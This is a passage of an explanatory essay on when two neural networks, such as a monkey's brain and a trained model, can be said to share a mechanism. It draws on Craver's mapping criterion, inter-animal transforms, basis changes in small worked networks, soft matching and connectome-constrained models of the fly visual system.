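# Same task, different neurons: when two networks can be said to share a mechanism

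## The question and the terms it uses

A neural network is a collection of simple elements that pass signals to one another along connections. The elements can be nerve cells in a brain or numbers in a computer's memory. Researchers often compare the two kinds of network, usually to explain how the brain works. A scientist who cannot take a brain apart builds an artificial network that resembles it, takes that apart instead, and hopes that the findings apply to the brain. They apply only if the two networks work in the same way, and researchers disagree about what evidence would show that they do.

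### Three networks, one task

Take a simple memory task. A monkey sees a spot flash somewhere on a screen, waits three seconds in the dark, and then looks at the place where the spot was. Some group of neurons in its brain holds the position during the wait. Call that group the reference network: it is the network whose workings someone wants to explain. (In many studies the reference network is itself a simulation, which has the advantage that the experimenter knows the right answer. Papers of that kind often call it the teacher.)

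An artificial network consists of units. Each unit holds one number, its activity, which stands roughly for a neuron's firing rate. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit drives or suppresses another. To find its own activity, a unit multiplies each incoming activity by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function f, for example one that turns every negative number into zero:

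rᵢ = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ rⱼ + bᵢ)

In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins treat this formula as a provisional description of real neurons too, calling it reasonably accurate for the visual system but certainly not complete. In a recurrent network, the connections form loops, so activity at one moment feeds into activity at the next. The memory task needs such loops because the screen is dark during the wait, and the network can rely only on its own activity.

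Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, then repeatedly measures an error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Two models of the monkey can differ only in the error they minimise. A fitted network minimises the gap between the activity of its units and the activity that electrodes recorded in the reference network. A task-trained network minimises the gap between its answer and the true position of the spot, and its training uses no recordings.

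Both models tend to be overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than their task requires. A network of 100 units that all connect to one another and to themselves has 10,000 weights, far more than it takes to remember a point on a screen. Very different sets of weights may therefore perform the task equally well, which researchers call degeneracy.

### The two inferences

A unit's tuning is the way its activity varies with the stimulus. A neuron with upper-left tuning fires most when the spot was at the upper left, and less the further away the spot was. Suppose the task-trained network remembers positions as well as the monkey does, but hardly any of its units are tuned like a recorded neuron. One reader concludes that it works by a different mechanism from the monkey's. The fitted network reproduces the recordings almost perfectly, so another reader concludes that it has the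 monkey's mechanism. "Mechanism" here means the causal organisation by which a network turns inputs into outputs, described at a stated level of detail.

Each conclusion depends on an unstated premise. Inferring different mechanisms from different tuning assumes that networks with the same mechanism have the same tuning, unit for unit. That is true if the mechanism is defined to include the tuning of single units, but not if the description allows the units to be reordered or the same signals to be spread over them in other combinations.

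Inferring that two networks share a mechanism because their activity matches assumes that no other mechanism could have produced that activity. A good fit does not establish this, but knowledge that rules out the alternatives could, such as a map of the wiring. So could an experiment for which the alternatives predict different results, such as silencing some neurons and checking what the model predicts. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) makes the same distinction for models of the whole brain: agreement with measurements shows that a proposed mechanism is compatible with the data, and perhaps sufficient to produce them, but not that it is the actual cause.

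### Levels at which networks can agree

| Level | Two networks agree when | They may still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | they give the same answers to the same inputs | everything inside |
| Geometry of population activity | inputs that evoke similar patterns across the units of one network also do so in the other | which units carry the patterns, and what produces them |
| Dynamics | their activity changes over time by the same rule and settles into corresponding states | the connections that give rise to the rule |
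| Algorithm | they go through the same intermediate steps | how the units carry out each step |
| Causal organisation | corresponding parts influence one another in the same way, so that the same intervention has the same effect | the number and order of units within each part |
| Individual units | every unit in one has a partner in the other with the same tuning | the connections behind the tuning |

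Two networks can satisfy one row of the table without satisfying every row above it. The last row is the strictest about tuning, but tuning describes activity, so two networks could match neuron by neuron in tuning and still have different connections.

Multiplication shows the same thing without any neurons. Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, notes in passing that one can multiply with two sticks marked in logarithmic scales, and that most people do not multiply that way. Sliding one stick along the other adds two lengths, and because the lengths are logarithms, the sum marks the product. A schoolchild with a pencil works digit by digit and carries. Both methods get 6 from 2 and 3, but they use different algorithms, and the difference shows in their errors. On sticks where the scale from 1 to 10 is 25 centimetres long, a slip of one millimetre puts every product off by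 about 0.9 per cent. A child who forgets to carry a 1 into the tens column gets an answer exactly 10 too low, however large the product. A second pair of sticks, made of brass and half as long, would differ from the first in every measurement of its parts but would still multiply by adding logarithms.

### Matching parts to parts

Craver's own main example is a fitted model. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the brief electrical pulse by which a neuron signals, using data from the giant axon of the squid. The sodium current in their model is

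G m³h (V − V_Na)

where G is the largest possible conductance, V the voltage (both voltages count from the cell's resting level), V_Na the voltage at which sodium stops flowing on balance, and m and h are quantities between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time. The expression m³h has an inviting physical reading: three particles in the membrane must all have moved into place, and a fourth must not be blocking the way. Hodgkin and Huxley had such a picture in mind and declined to believe it on the strength of the fit. Equations of a very different form would probably have done as well, they wrote, and the success of their own "is no evidence in favour of the mechanism".

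Craver calls a model how-possibly if it describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, and how-actually if it describes the parts that do. A how-actually model of the action potential was not possible until biochemists had isolated and sequenced the ion channels in the membrane. Craver looks for differences between how-possibly mechanisms in abnormal conditions. Two mechanisms may account equally well for normal action potentials but behave differently when, for instance, a poison blocks the sodium channels.

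Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, generalised the demand. They argue that a model explains only if its elements map plausibly onto elements of the mechanism. This condition, model-to-mechanism mapping (3M), requires first that the variables in the model correspond to components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and second that the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the components. The fitted network from the memory task easily meets the first requirement, since each of its units stands for a recorded neuron. To meet the second, its weights would have to correspond to the influence that real neurons have on one another, and fitting the network to activity does not test whether they do.

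Not everyone accepts 3M as a condition on all explanation. Ross reports that defenders of dynamical models think these models can explain without referring to the underlying mechanism. Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, discusses work in computational neuroscience that fits the condition badly. Zednik (2011) takes a middle position, that the mathematics of dynamical systems sometimes states general laws and sometimes describes a mechanism. If he is right, sharing dynamics can mean sharing a mechanism, at a fairly abstract level.

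### How alike are two animals?

3M does not specify how fine the parts should be. Cao and Yamins keep this condition and add two requirements that narrow the choice. One is that the model must run, meaning that it must produce the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. The best level of description is the least detailed one at which the model still does this. Ion channels can be left out if the predictions still hold without them. A diagram with a single box for each brain area is too coarse, because it cannot take an image and return a category.

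Their other requirement concerns what counts as a match. No two monkeys have the same brain, so "the monkey visual system" already refers to a population of differing individuals, and scientists need some rule of translation even to carry a finding from one animal to the next. Cao and Yamins propose to hold models to that same rule. For the higher visual areas they suggest, provisionally, that it is linear:

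nᵢᵀ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ nⱼˢ(x)

The response of neuron i in animal T to any stimulus x is a weighted sum of the responses of the neurons in the same area of animal S. One-to-one matching is the special case in which each sum has a single term. Cao and Yamins think one-to-one matching may largely work in the retina, where circuits look much the same in every member of a species. They think it is almost certainly too strict for higher areas shaped by experience. So different tuning would be decent evidence of a different mechanism in the retina but poor evidence of one in higher areas.

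The correlation between animals also serves as the benchmark for networks. When Cao and Yamins wrote, the best vision networks, trained only to categorise images, predicted the responses of neurons in a high visual area of the monkey with a correlation of about 0.7. The correlation between two monkeys was about 0.8, according to an unpublished estimate.

A model can predict very well and still not meet the standard. Cao and Yamins discuss a seven-layer network that other researchers had fitted to a detailed biophysical model of a single neuron. The network reproduced that neuron's responses on held-out test data. But the neuron does not contain seven subsystems in series, and the network's weights don't correspond to anything in it. Any description coarse enough to make the two correspond would leave out too much to specify a working system.

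Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) applied the proposal in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*. They first tested several ways of predicting one copy of a vision network's activity from another's, using copies trained from different random starting points. Matching unit to unit did worst. Linear maps did better, though only moderately well in the middle layers. The best method undid the nonlinear function f, applied a linear map, and then applied f again. Before f, the copies' activities were nearly linear transformations of each other. The methods ranked in much the same order on recordings from 31 mice. On human brain scans, unit-to-unit matching was again worst, but a plain linear map was best, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the effect of f.

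Thobani and colleagues found that strict matching is also worse at telling different mechanisms apart. A method that finds little similarity between the same brain area in two mice has trouble showing that two different areas are even less similar. The researchers grant that random starting points may be a poor stand-in for the ways real animals differ. Still, anyone who infers a different mechanism from a failed unit match has to explain why the same inference doesn't apply to two healthy mice.

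Tuning still matters. An unrestricted linear map could turn a population with many face-selective neurons into one with few, and real animals do not differ in that way. Cao and Yamins therefore expect the true rule to lie between one-to-one matching and unrestricted linear maps.

### Multiple realisation

Philosophers call a kind of state or process multiply realisable if different physical kinds can all produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in the 1960s, using pain as his example. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, but their brains are unlikely to share one physical state whenever they do. If Putnam is right, a task-trained network that performs like a monkey may well be a second realisation of the same capacity, and its performance is little evidence of how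 the monkey does the task.

Critics reply that multiple realisation is rarer than it looks. In an argument set out in the later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Lawrence Shapiro says that steel and aluminium corkscrews do not realise the kind in two ways, because the metal makes no difference to pulling corks. When two devices do differ in what matters to the job, Shapiro argues, they have so little in common that grouping them under one kind teaches us almost nothing. Carl Gillett objects that Shapiro assumes a property and its realiser belong to the same thing, whereas defenders of multiple realisation had in mind the properties of a whole and of its parts. Gillett's reading seems the natural one for a neural network, where a population holds a memory and single units do not. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale make a complaint that bears directly on networks.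 They say that defenders of multiple realisation describe psychological states coarsely and brain states finely, and are then surprised that one psychological state goes with many brain states.

In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, Polger and Shapiro propose that two things realise a kind differently if one scientific classification groups them together and another separates them, if what separates them is among the things that make them members of the shared kind, and if the difference goes beyond ordinary variation within that kind. Two crows with different numbers of feathers do not realise a wing in different ways. By this test, two networks that differ only in the order of their units do not count as different realisations either. The sticks and the schoolchild have a far better claim to be different realisations of a multiplier, since the way each arrives at the product both separates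 them and makes each a multiplier.

### Why the level has to come first

David Lewis used a lottery to show how Putnam's defenders and critics can sometimes both be right. "There is only one winning number", "the winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict one another until we add "per week", "this week" and "last week", respectively. Similarly, "these networks share a mechanism" and "these networks have different mechanisms" can both be true of the same pair if the first refers to their algorithm and the second to their wiring. Unless the level is specified, there is nothing definite to dispute.

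Choosing a level of description settles only what the question is. Craver makes this point about explanation in general. Which information is relevant varies with the context, but whether a given fact is relevant in that context is as objective as anything else. Once a researcher says that two networks use "the same algorithm", whether they go through the same steps is a matter of fact, and the researcher can be wrong about it. The choice of level also has limits. The description has to be detailed enough to run and equally detailed for both networks, and it should not require a model to resemble an animal more closely than one animal resembles another.

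How closely a model must match the monkey's brain depends on what a scientist wants to know. The model must be right about a particular neuron and its connections if the scientist wants to predict the effect of silencing that neuron with an electrode. A network with quite different tuning might still correctly show whether the monkey remembers the position of the spot or the eye movement it is about to make.

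## A small example: different units, same computation

Two units are enough to show how far tuning can change while a computation stays exactly the same. Leave out the nonlinear function f for now, so that each unit simply adds up its weighted inputs. Write z for the pair of activities, J for the table of weights between the units (row i holds the weights into unit i), b for the weights from an outside input u, and c for the weights that turn the activities into an output y:

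z(t+1) = J z(t) + b u(t)

y(t) = cᵀ z(t)

The network in this example makes echoes. Unit 1 receives the input with weight 0.8 and the activity of unit 2 with weight 0.6. Unit 2 copies the activity unit 1 had one step earlier. The output is the activity of unit 1. A single input of 1 produces the outputs 0.8, 0, 0.48, 0, 0.288 and so on, an echo every second step, each 60 per cent as large as the one before.

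### Changing the units but not the output

Pick any invertible 2 × 2 matrix Q and define new activities z′ = Qz. Multiplying the first equation by Q, and writing Q⁻¹z′ for z, gives

z′(t+1) = QJQ⁻¹ z′(t) + Qb u(t)

The output is still cᵀz, which equals cᵀQ⁻¹z′, so the new readout weights are (Q⁻¹)ᵀc. A network built with these weights would give the same output as the old one for every input.

Two choices of Q are worth working out. One swaps the units, and the other rotates the plane of activities by 45 degrees.

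| Network | Into unit 1, from units 1 and 2 | Into unit 2, from units 1 and 2 | Input weights | Readout weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 and 0.6 | 1 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Swapped | 0 and 1 | 0.6 and 0 | 0 and 0.8 | 0 and 1 |
| Rotated | −0.8 and −0.2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.57 and 0.57 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

All three turn a single input of 1 into 0.8, 0, 0.48, 0, 0.288.

Now suppose all three networks receive the same long stream of independent random numbers, and we correlate unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2. With these weights, the original network's two units vary equally strongly and independently of each other, so both correlations between the original and the swapped network are 0. Relabelling the units raises both correlations to 1, which shows that the zeros don't mean the networks have nothing in common.

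Relabelling the rotated network's units does not make them match those of the original network. Unit 1 carries (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and unit 2 carries (z₁ + z₂)/√2, so each correlates with the same-numbered unit in the original at 1/√2, or about 0.71. Swapping the labels, the only other possible ordering, makes the match worse, because one pair then correlates at 0.71 and the other at −0.71.

The rotated network also has different wiring, although its dynamics are the same as the original's. In the original, the only connections are the two between the units. The rotated network has all four possible connections, and its unit 1 suppresses itself.

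If two linear networks respond identically to every input, then, except in degenerate cases, they differ only by a change of basis, meaning that some invertible matrix turns one into the other. Albertini and Sontag restate this result from classical control theory in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*.

### How wiring limits relabelling

Swapping the units left the computation unchanged because nothing depended on which unit was called 1. Each unit's connections must move with it. In a recurrent network, each unit both sends and receives signals, so the same reordering must apply to the rows and columns of J (*Universal Neural Functionals*, 2024).

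Suppose a network has three inputs, three hidden units and one output, and each hidden unit receives all the inputs and drives the output. Training has to assign three roles, and any hidden unit can take any of them, so 3! = 6 arrangements compute the same thing. If the random starting weights determine which unit takes which role, two training runs produce the same arrangement one time in six. With ten hidden units, there are 3,628,800 arrangements. A researcher who has a connectome may instead fix in advance which units connect to which, and let training set only the connection strengths. Relabelling the units may then be impossible.

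Cutting most of the connections can leave hidden unit A with only input 1, B with only input 2 and C with only input 3. A's job then cannot move to B, because B has no connection from input 1. The same is true of every other pair, so only one ordering of the units remains. If a unit's tuning now differs from that of its counterpart in the reference network, relabeling cannot explain the difference. When connections partly overlap, the number of possible orderings falls in between. For example, if A and B have the same partners and C has its own, two orderings remain.

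The count covers only relabelling. Sparse wiring still leaves the connection strengths free to vary, and training can find strengths that do the task in another way. Finding out whether sparse wiring makes a trained network's units more like real neurons requires measurement, as in the fly's visual system.

### Spare units and shared variables

The echo network has no spare units, but most trained networks do, and spare units add new ways to differ. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) works out what these units can do when a large feedforward network reproduces the output of a smaller one perfectly. Suppose one unit of the small network contributes a·f(w·x + b) to the next layer, where x is the input, w and b are the unit's incoming weights and constant, and a is its outgoing weight. The large network must contain at least one unit with the same w and b, apart from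 a possible change of sign or scale. It may contain several such duplicates, as long as their outgoing weights add up to a. If a is 1, for example, two duplicates could have outgoing weights of 0.7 and 0.3, or 5 and −4.

The larger network may also contain units whose contributions cancel. Two units with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 2 and −2 together contribute nothing to the output, whatever their tuning. Each may resemble nothing in the small network, even though the two networks' outputs agree perfectly. Silencing only one of the pair would still change the output, and there may be no experiment on a single unit of the small network that has the same effect.

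Martinelli and colleagues based a method on this catalogue. They trained several large networks to imitate the same small one and kept only the units that recurred across them. This recovered the small network's incoming weights, using less than 10 per cent more units than it had, so the original units were still present among the spare ones. The method relies on nearly perfect imitation, which took networks about four times as wide as the small one. Brain recordings are a much harder case because they are noisy and the neurons do not all share one known f.

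In *Emergent rate-based dynamics in duplicate-free populations of spiking neurons*, Schmutz, Brea and Gerstner (2023) write that the classical argument that spiking neurons can behave like the smooth units of a recurrent network assumes every neuron has many duplicates. They show that the same behaviour can emerge in populations without duplicates.

One way for this to happen is low-rank connectivity. Suppose that the weight from unit j to unit i in a network of N units is mᵢnⱼ/N, the product of a number belonging to the receiver and a number belonging to the sender. The recurrent input to unit i is then mᵢκ, where

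κ = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ f(zⱼ)

There are N² weights, but the units interact through only one number, κ. Adding a second product to each weight gives two such shared variables, and so on. Each unit receives its own mixture of the shared variables as recurrent input. If a second large network is built by drawing every unit's m and n afresh from the same distribution, the averages that define the shared variables come out almost the same. The two networks therefore perform almost the same computation, even though no unit in the second is a copy of a unit in the first.

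Whether relabelling units can hide the difference between the two networks depends on how many variables the units share. Suppose the variables are uncorrelated and equally strong, and each unit mixes them in a random direction. With two variables, a population of 100 units contains a close match for almost any tuning. With 20 variables, the best of 100 candidates typically correlates with a given unit at only about 0.5, even though the two networks share all 20 variables. Nonlinear units can cause the same difficulty with fewer variables, because a few variables can then drive activity that spreads over many dimensions. *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*, by Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues, shows this with a solvable model.

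Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner (2026), in *Linking neural manifolds to circuit structure in recurrent networks*, extend the argument to spiking networks, showing that circuits with different topologies can produce equivalent low-dimensional dynamics. Their work concerns two spaces, one of single-neuron preferences and one of population activity. In the mouse's head-direction system, for example, each neuron prefers one direction, so the preferences lie on a ring. The population's joint activity moves within a low-dimensional set of states called the neural manifold. In a conference abstract on the same project, Pezon (2024) reports that the two spaces need not have the same shape or even the same number of dimensions. *Finding clues to circuit structure in population dynamics and single-neuron selectivity* (2026), a commentary in the same journal as Pezon, Schmutz and Gerstner's paper, explains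 that in these models, low-dimensional dynamics can coexist with single-neuron selectivity anywhere from ordered to fully random.

Pezon and colleagues still find tuning informative, because each circuit structure restricts which distributions of single-neuron properties can occur. They use this restriction to derive simple criteria for comparing models with recordings. This suggests that comparing how tuning is distributed across each population is more useful than matching individual neurons. If preferences cluster in a few groups in one population and spread evenly in another, the two populations probably have different circuits, even if their collective dynamics match.

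### When the permitted changes go too far

The algebra at the start allowed any invertible Q, which is far too permissive for many purposes. In a different network, J has the rows (0.5, 4) and (0, 0.4). On its own, unit 1 keeps half its activity from one step to the next, and unit 2 keeps 40 per cent. Unit 2 also drives unit 1 with a weight of 4. The input enters at unit 2 with weight 1, and the output is the activity of unit 1. A single input of 1 then produces the outputs 0, 4, 3.6, 2.44 and so on. The output rises before it decays because unit 2 amplifies the signal on its way to unit 1.

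If we replace z₁ with z₁ + 40z₂ and leave z₂ as it is, the recurrent weights become diag(0.5, 0.4), so each unit acts only on itself and the connection of weight 4 disappears. The input weights become 40 and 1, and the readout weights become 1 and −40. The network now computes the same outputs by subtraction: 40 − 40, 20 − 16, 10 − 6.4, 5 − 2.56.

A little noise makes the two networks behave differently. When each unit receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 at every step, unit 1 of the original network fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 6.3, because it receives amplified noise from unit 2. Unit 1 of the diagonal network fluctuates by only about 1.2. The output, however, fluctuates by about 6.3 in the original network and about 44 in the diagonal network, whose readout multiplies the noise in unit 2 by 40. The responses would agree only if the noise went through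 the change of basis too, so that a disturbance to one unit of the first network became a particular joint disturbance to both units of the second. Noise in real neurons is not transformed this way, and neither is the effect of silencing a single cell with an electrode.

If we allow every invertible change of basis, we must therefore count these two networks as the same, even though a unit drives its neighbour in one and the units never interact in the other. The difference matters in practice because researchers who fit a model to part of a circuit can mistake a feedforward chain, in which units pass activity along, for a line attractor, in which the network sustains the activity.

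Rotations are safer because they preserve lengths and angles, so noise that is equal and independent across the units stays that way. But no rotation can make J diagonal in this example. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (Dräger, 2026) uses rotations to examine trained networks with f = tanh, an S-shaped function. Dräger rotates the coordinates until the weights separate into two parts, one for how each pattern of activity sustains itself and one for how patterns drive each other. He then deletes some of the influences between patterns, rotates back, and runs the network without retraining it.

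The results differed from network to network. In one network of 72 units trained to repeat a sequence of eight symbols, deleting one group of driving influences left accuracy at 1.00, while deleting another cut it to about 0.64, where guessing would give 0.5. Dräger also trained networks on a task in which the context determines which input to add up over time. Deleting the first group in these networks raised their error from about 0.01 to about 0.95, on a scale where always answering with the average scores 1. Dräger grants that the copying network may have been able to do without this group only because the task never sent activity in its direction. Either way, nobody can leave such connections out of the description of a network without testing that network.

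Perfect correlation between matched units is not enough to show that two networks share a mechanism. In *Synaptic balancing*, Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021) give an example with two recurrent units and an f for which doubling any input doubles the result. They multiply each unit's incoming weights by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor. No connection appears, disappears or changes sign. Each unit's activity changes only in scale, so its correlation with its partner is 1, and the network's output is identical. But the two networks respond differently to noise added to their units.

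Anyone comparing networks must choose which changes to permit and justify the choice. Relabelling is easy to justify because the numbering of neurons doesn't affect how the brain works. Rotation suits claims about dynamics or the geometry of population activity. An arbitrary change of basis is defensible if the claim concerns only the noise-free relation between input and output, but it cannot support a prediction about the effect of stimulating one neuron.

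### The case against treating units as arbitrary

Most of the freedom to change basis in these examples came from leaving out f. Real neurons and most artificial units are nonlinear, and f acts on each unit separately. A change of basis leaves a nonlinear layer's computation intact only if changing the basis and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then changing the basis. The 45-degree rotation fails this test when f turns negative numbers into zero. Rotating the activities (0, 1) gives (−0.71, 0.71), which f turns into (0, 0.71). Applying f first leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and rotating then gives (−0.71, 0.71).

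For this f, only relabelling combined with positive rescaling passes the test, as *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) explains. *Relative Representations* (2024) reports that several other common choices of f, including the sigmoid, also permit only relabelling combined with some rescaling of individual units.

Albertini and Sontag had already proved that if two nonlinear recurrent networks with the same f give the same output for every possible input, then, barring exceptional cases, they have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from the order of the units. If f is symmetric about zero, as tanh is, a unit may also have the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights reversed. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, their companion paper on networks that run in steps, they count 2ⁿn! such variants for n units.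 A network with two units therefore has eight variants, while a linear network has infinitely many.

Albertini and Sontag's theorem rules out exact rotations, but it applies less to the kind of redundancy found in trained networks. It requires agreement on every input, whereas two networks trained on the same task agree only approximately, and only on inputs like those in training. The version for networks that run in steps also assumes that no two units have equal or opposite input weights, which excludes duplicate units. Two large low-rank networks with different random mixtures can perform the same task almost equally well without contradicting the theorem.

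So it is an empirical question whether networks trained separately end up with similar units. Testing it requires a score that ignores the order of the units but not their tuning. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, propose one. For two networks of equal size, it is the average correlation between units after the best possible one-to-one pairing. The swapped echo network scores 1 against the original, and the rotated one scores 0.71. For networks of unequal size, a unit can divide its match among several partners:

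s = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the share of the match that goes to unit i of the first network and unit j of the second. All units within a network have equal shares, and each unit's share must be fully used. This rule prevents a large network from scoring well just because it has many kinds of unit. Suppose X and Y have three units each, with no tuning in common, and Z has six units, three like those of X and three like those of Y. Pairing each unit of X or Y with its best partner in Z would rate both networks as identical to Z, although X and Y are nothing alike. Soft matching gives Z a score of 0.5 against each.

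Khosla and Williams trained copies of ResNet20, an image-recognition network, from different random starting weights. They then rotated the activity of one copy step by step towards a random basis, scoring its similarity to another copy at each step. The score fell steadily in both early and late layers, whereas rotation should have made no difference on average if the units were arbitrary. Rotation also lowered the score when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, a network of a different design, and networks trained on different sets of images. The directions of individual units in the space of activity are therefore privileged axes, meaning that separately trained networks align along them more than expected by chance.

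Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues later reported such agreement between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input (*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, 2025). They also found that the axes that brains and networks use have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring.

These results refute the claim that units are arbitrary, but they don't show that a mismatch between units means a different mechanism. Khosla and Williams describe the axes of separately trained networks as similar but not identical, even though those networks had the same design and did the same task. The score may also miss shared features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) suspect that two networks can spread the same features over their neurons in different combinations, which would interfere with soft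 matching.

Researchers also disagree on whether strict matching is better at telling systems apart. Khosla and Williams compared four image networks with human brain scans. Linear prediction ranked the networks similarly for all three visual pathways they examined, while soft matching separated convolutional networks from transformers and one pathway from the others. But Thobani and colleagues found unit-to-unit matching worse at telling systems apart.

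The most ambitious defence of single units is a theorem in *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) about when two networks that match on looser measures must also match unit by unit. It concerns two networks whose activities, before f is applied, are linear transformations of each other at two adjacent layers. If f turns negative numbers into zero, it has a kink at zero, so each unit has a kink at a particular place among the inputs. If the task's inputs fall on both sides of the kink and the next layer uses the unit, the kink shows up in that layer. A linear map cannot erase or move it, so the other network must have a unit with its kink in the same place. Under further conditions, agreement at the last layer alone implies agreement at all the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for minimal solutions to hard tasks, the choice of measure matters little.

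The theorem guarantees more matches when a layer has fewer spare units. Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by m, the smallest number of units in a layer whose nonlinearity a network must use to solve it. In a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d must have a partner in the other network. If a task needs 100 units and the layer has 100, all of them must have partners. If the task needs only ten, just ten are guaranteed partners and the other 90 may be tuned to anything. Yamins and Nayebi say it is still to be established whether brains are anywhere near minimal.

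## The fly visual system: predicting single neurons in sparse and dense networks

Anatomists have mapped the connections between neurons in the part of the fruit fly (*Drosophila melanogaster*) brain that detects motion. Most cell types there have names that carry over from one fly to the next. In a network built with this wiring and trained on a task, every unit has a definite counterpart in the animal, which leaves little freedom to relabel units. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built such a network and found that many of its units behaved like the neurons they stood for. To find out when this approach should work, they also ran a simulation with networks that recognise handwritten digits. Their reasoning about that simulation is a clear example of inferring different mechanisms from different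 tuning.

### A model built from a wiring diagram

A fly's eye has some 700 to 900 facets. Behind each facet lies a column of neurons, and many of the same cell types recur in column after column. The model has 721 columns, 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Electron microscopy supplied the number of synapses between neurons, and data on neurotransmitters and their receptors supplied most of the signs, meaning whether one cell excites or inhibits another. Neither source reveals how strong a synapse is or how quickly a cell responds, so training had to find those values. The voltage V of each neuron follows

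τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ α σ Nᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + V₀ + eᵢ

Here Nᵢⱼ is the synapse count, σ the sign and α the strength of a single synapse. The time constant τ sets how fast the cell responds, V₀ is its resting voltage, and e is the light input, which only the photoreceptors receive. The function f sets negative voltages to zero. Cells of the same type share τ and V₀, and all connections from one given type to another share α. That leaves 604 synapse strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages, or 734 free parameters. The 64 cell types have 65 time constants and resting voltages because one very large type counts as two units. A network of about the same size with unrestricted wiring would have 2.2 billion free parameters.

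Lappalainen and colleagues trained the fly network to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction in which each part of a scene moves, using clips from the animated film *Sintel*. A small second network, the decoder, computed the estimate from the activity of 34 of the unit types, and training adjusted both networks together. The decoder received only the current activity, so it could not detect motion by itself and the fly network had to do so. Training used no recordings from real neurons.

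They trained 50 models with the same wiring on the same task, and compared the predictions with recordings from 26 published studies. Some of these studies had established whether 32 cell types respond to brightening (ON) or darkening (OFF), and the models' median prediction was right for all 32. Other studies concerned T4 and T5, the first neurons along the fly's visual pathway that respond more to motion in one direction than in others. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each type has four subtypes, a to d, for the four cardinal directions. The models reproduced the division between bright and dark edges. They also correctly predicted that the cells that provide input to T4 and T5 are not tuned to direction.

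The result for direction selectivity is more informative than the one for ON and OFF preferences. Models with the correct wiring and random parameters also got the ON and OFF preferences right, so training added little there. But these models predicted direction selectivity badly, as did trained models given only the connections between cell types and not those between individual cells. To predict direction selectivity, a model needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

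### Reading digits with borrowed wiring

Lappalainen and colleagues varied how densely the units in artificial networks connect to see whether the predictions got worse, which nobody can do in a fly. They also knew the true activity of every unit in these networks.

Each reference network had six hidden layers of 128 units and learned to recognise handwritten digits. Every unit was either excitatory or inhibitory, as most real neurons are. The researchers made the networks sparse by pruning them: they trained each network, removed its weakest connections and trained it again, repeating this until only the desired percentage of connections remained. Two adjacent hidden layers can have up to 16,384 connections between them, so about 1,600 remain at 10 per cent connectivity and about 13,100 at 80 per cent. The researchers used 25 reference networks for each level of connectivity.

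The researchers then made a task-trained copy of each reference network. The copy had the same connections with the same signs, but its connection strengths and resting voltages started from random values, and training adjusted them to recognise digits. After training, the researchers showed both networks the same 10,000 test images, sampled 100 units in each hidden layer, and correlated each sampled unit with the unit in the same position in the other network.

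The median correlation was 0.85 at 10 per cent connectivity and only 0.38 at 80 per cent.

In another version, the copy also received a rough estimate of every connection's strength, equal to the true strength multiplied by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Training started from these estimates and penalised the copy for moving away from them. The median correlation now exceeded 0.9 at every level of connectivity.

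Lappalainen and colleagues reasoned that a sparse network, which has fewer connection strengths to determine, might support "fewer possible mechanisms by which to perform a given task". A copy trained on the task would then be more likely to find the true mechanism, and so to predict single neurons. They fairly describe the results as consistent with this hypothesis. The disputed inference reverses the argument: the units of a dense copy do not match those of the reference network, so the copy must have found a different mechanism.

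### Two explanations for a correlation of 0.38

A low correlation between units in the same position could mean that the copy recognises digits through different intermediate steps, or that it goes through the same steps but spreads them differently over its units.

An exact reordering of the units cannot explain much of the mismatch, even at 80 per cent, because only units with the same partners can be swapped. If the wiring were random, two units in a middle layer would match on any one possible connection with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The chance that they match on all 256 possible connections, 128 incoming and 128 outgoing, is about 1 in 10⁴³. Pruned wiring is not random, so this number is only a guide, but units with identical partners should still be very rare, except among those that pruning has left with hardly any connections.

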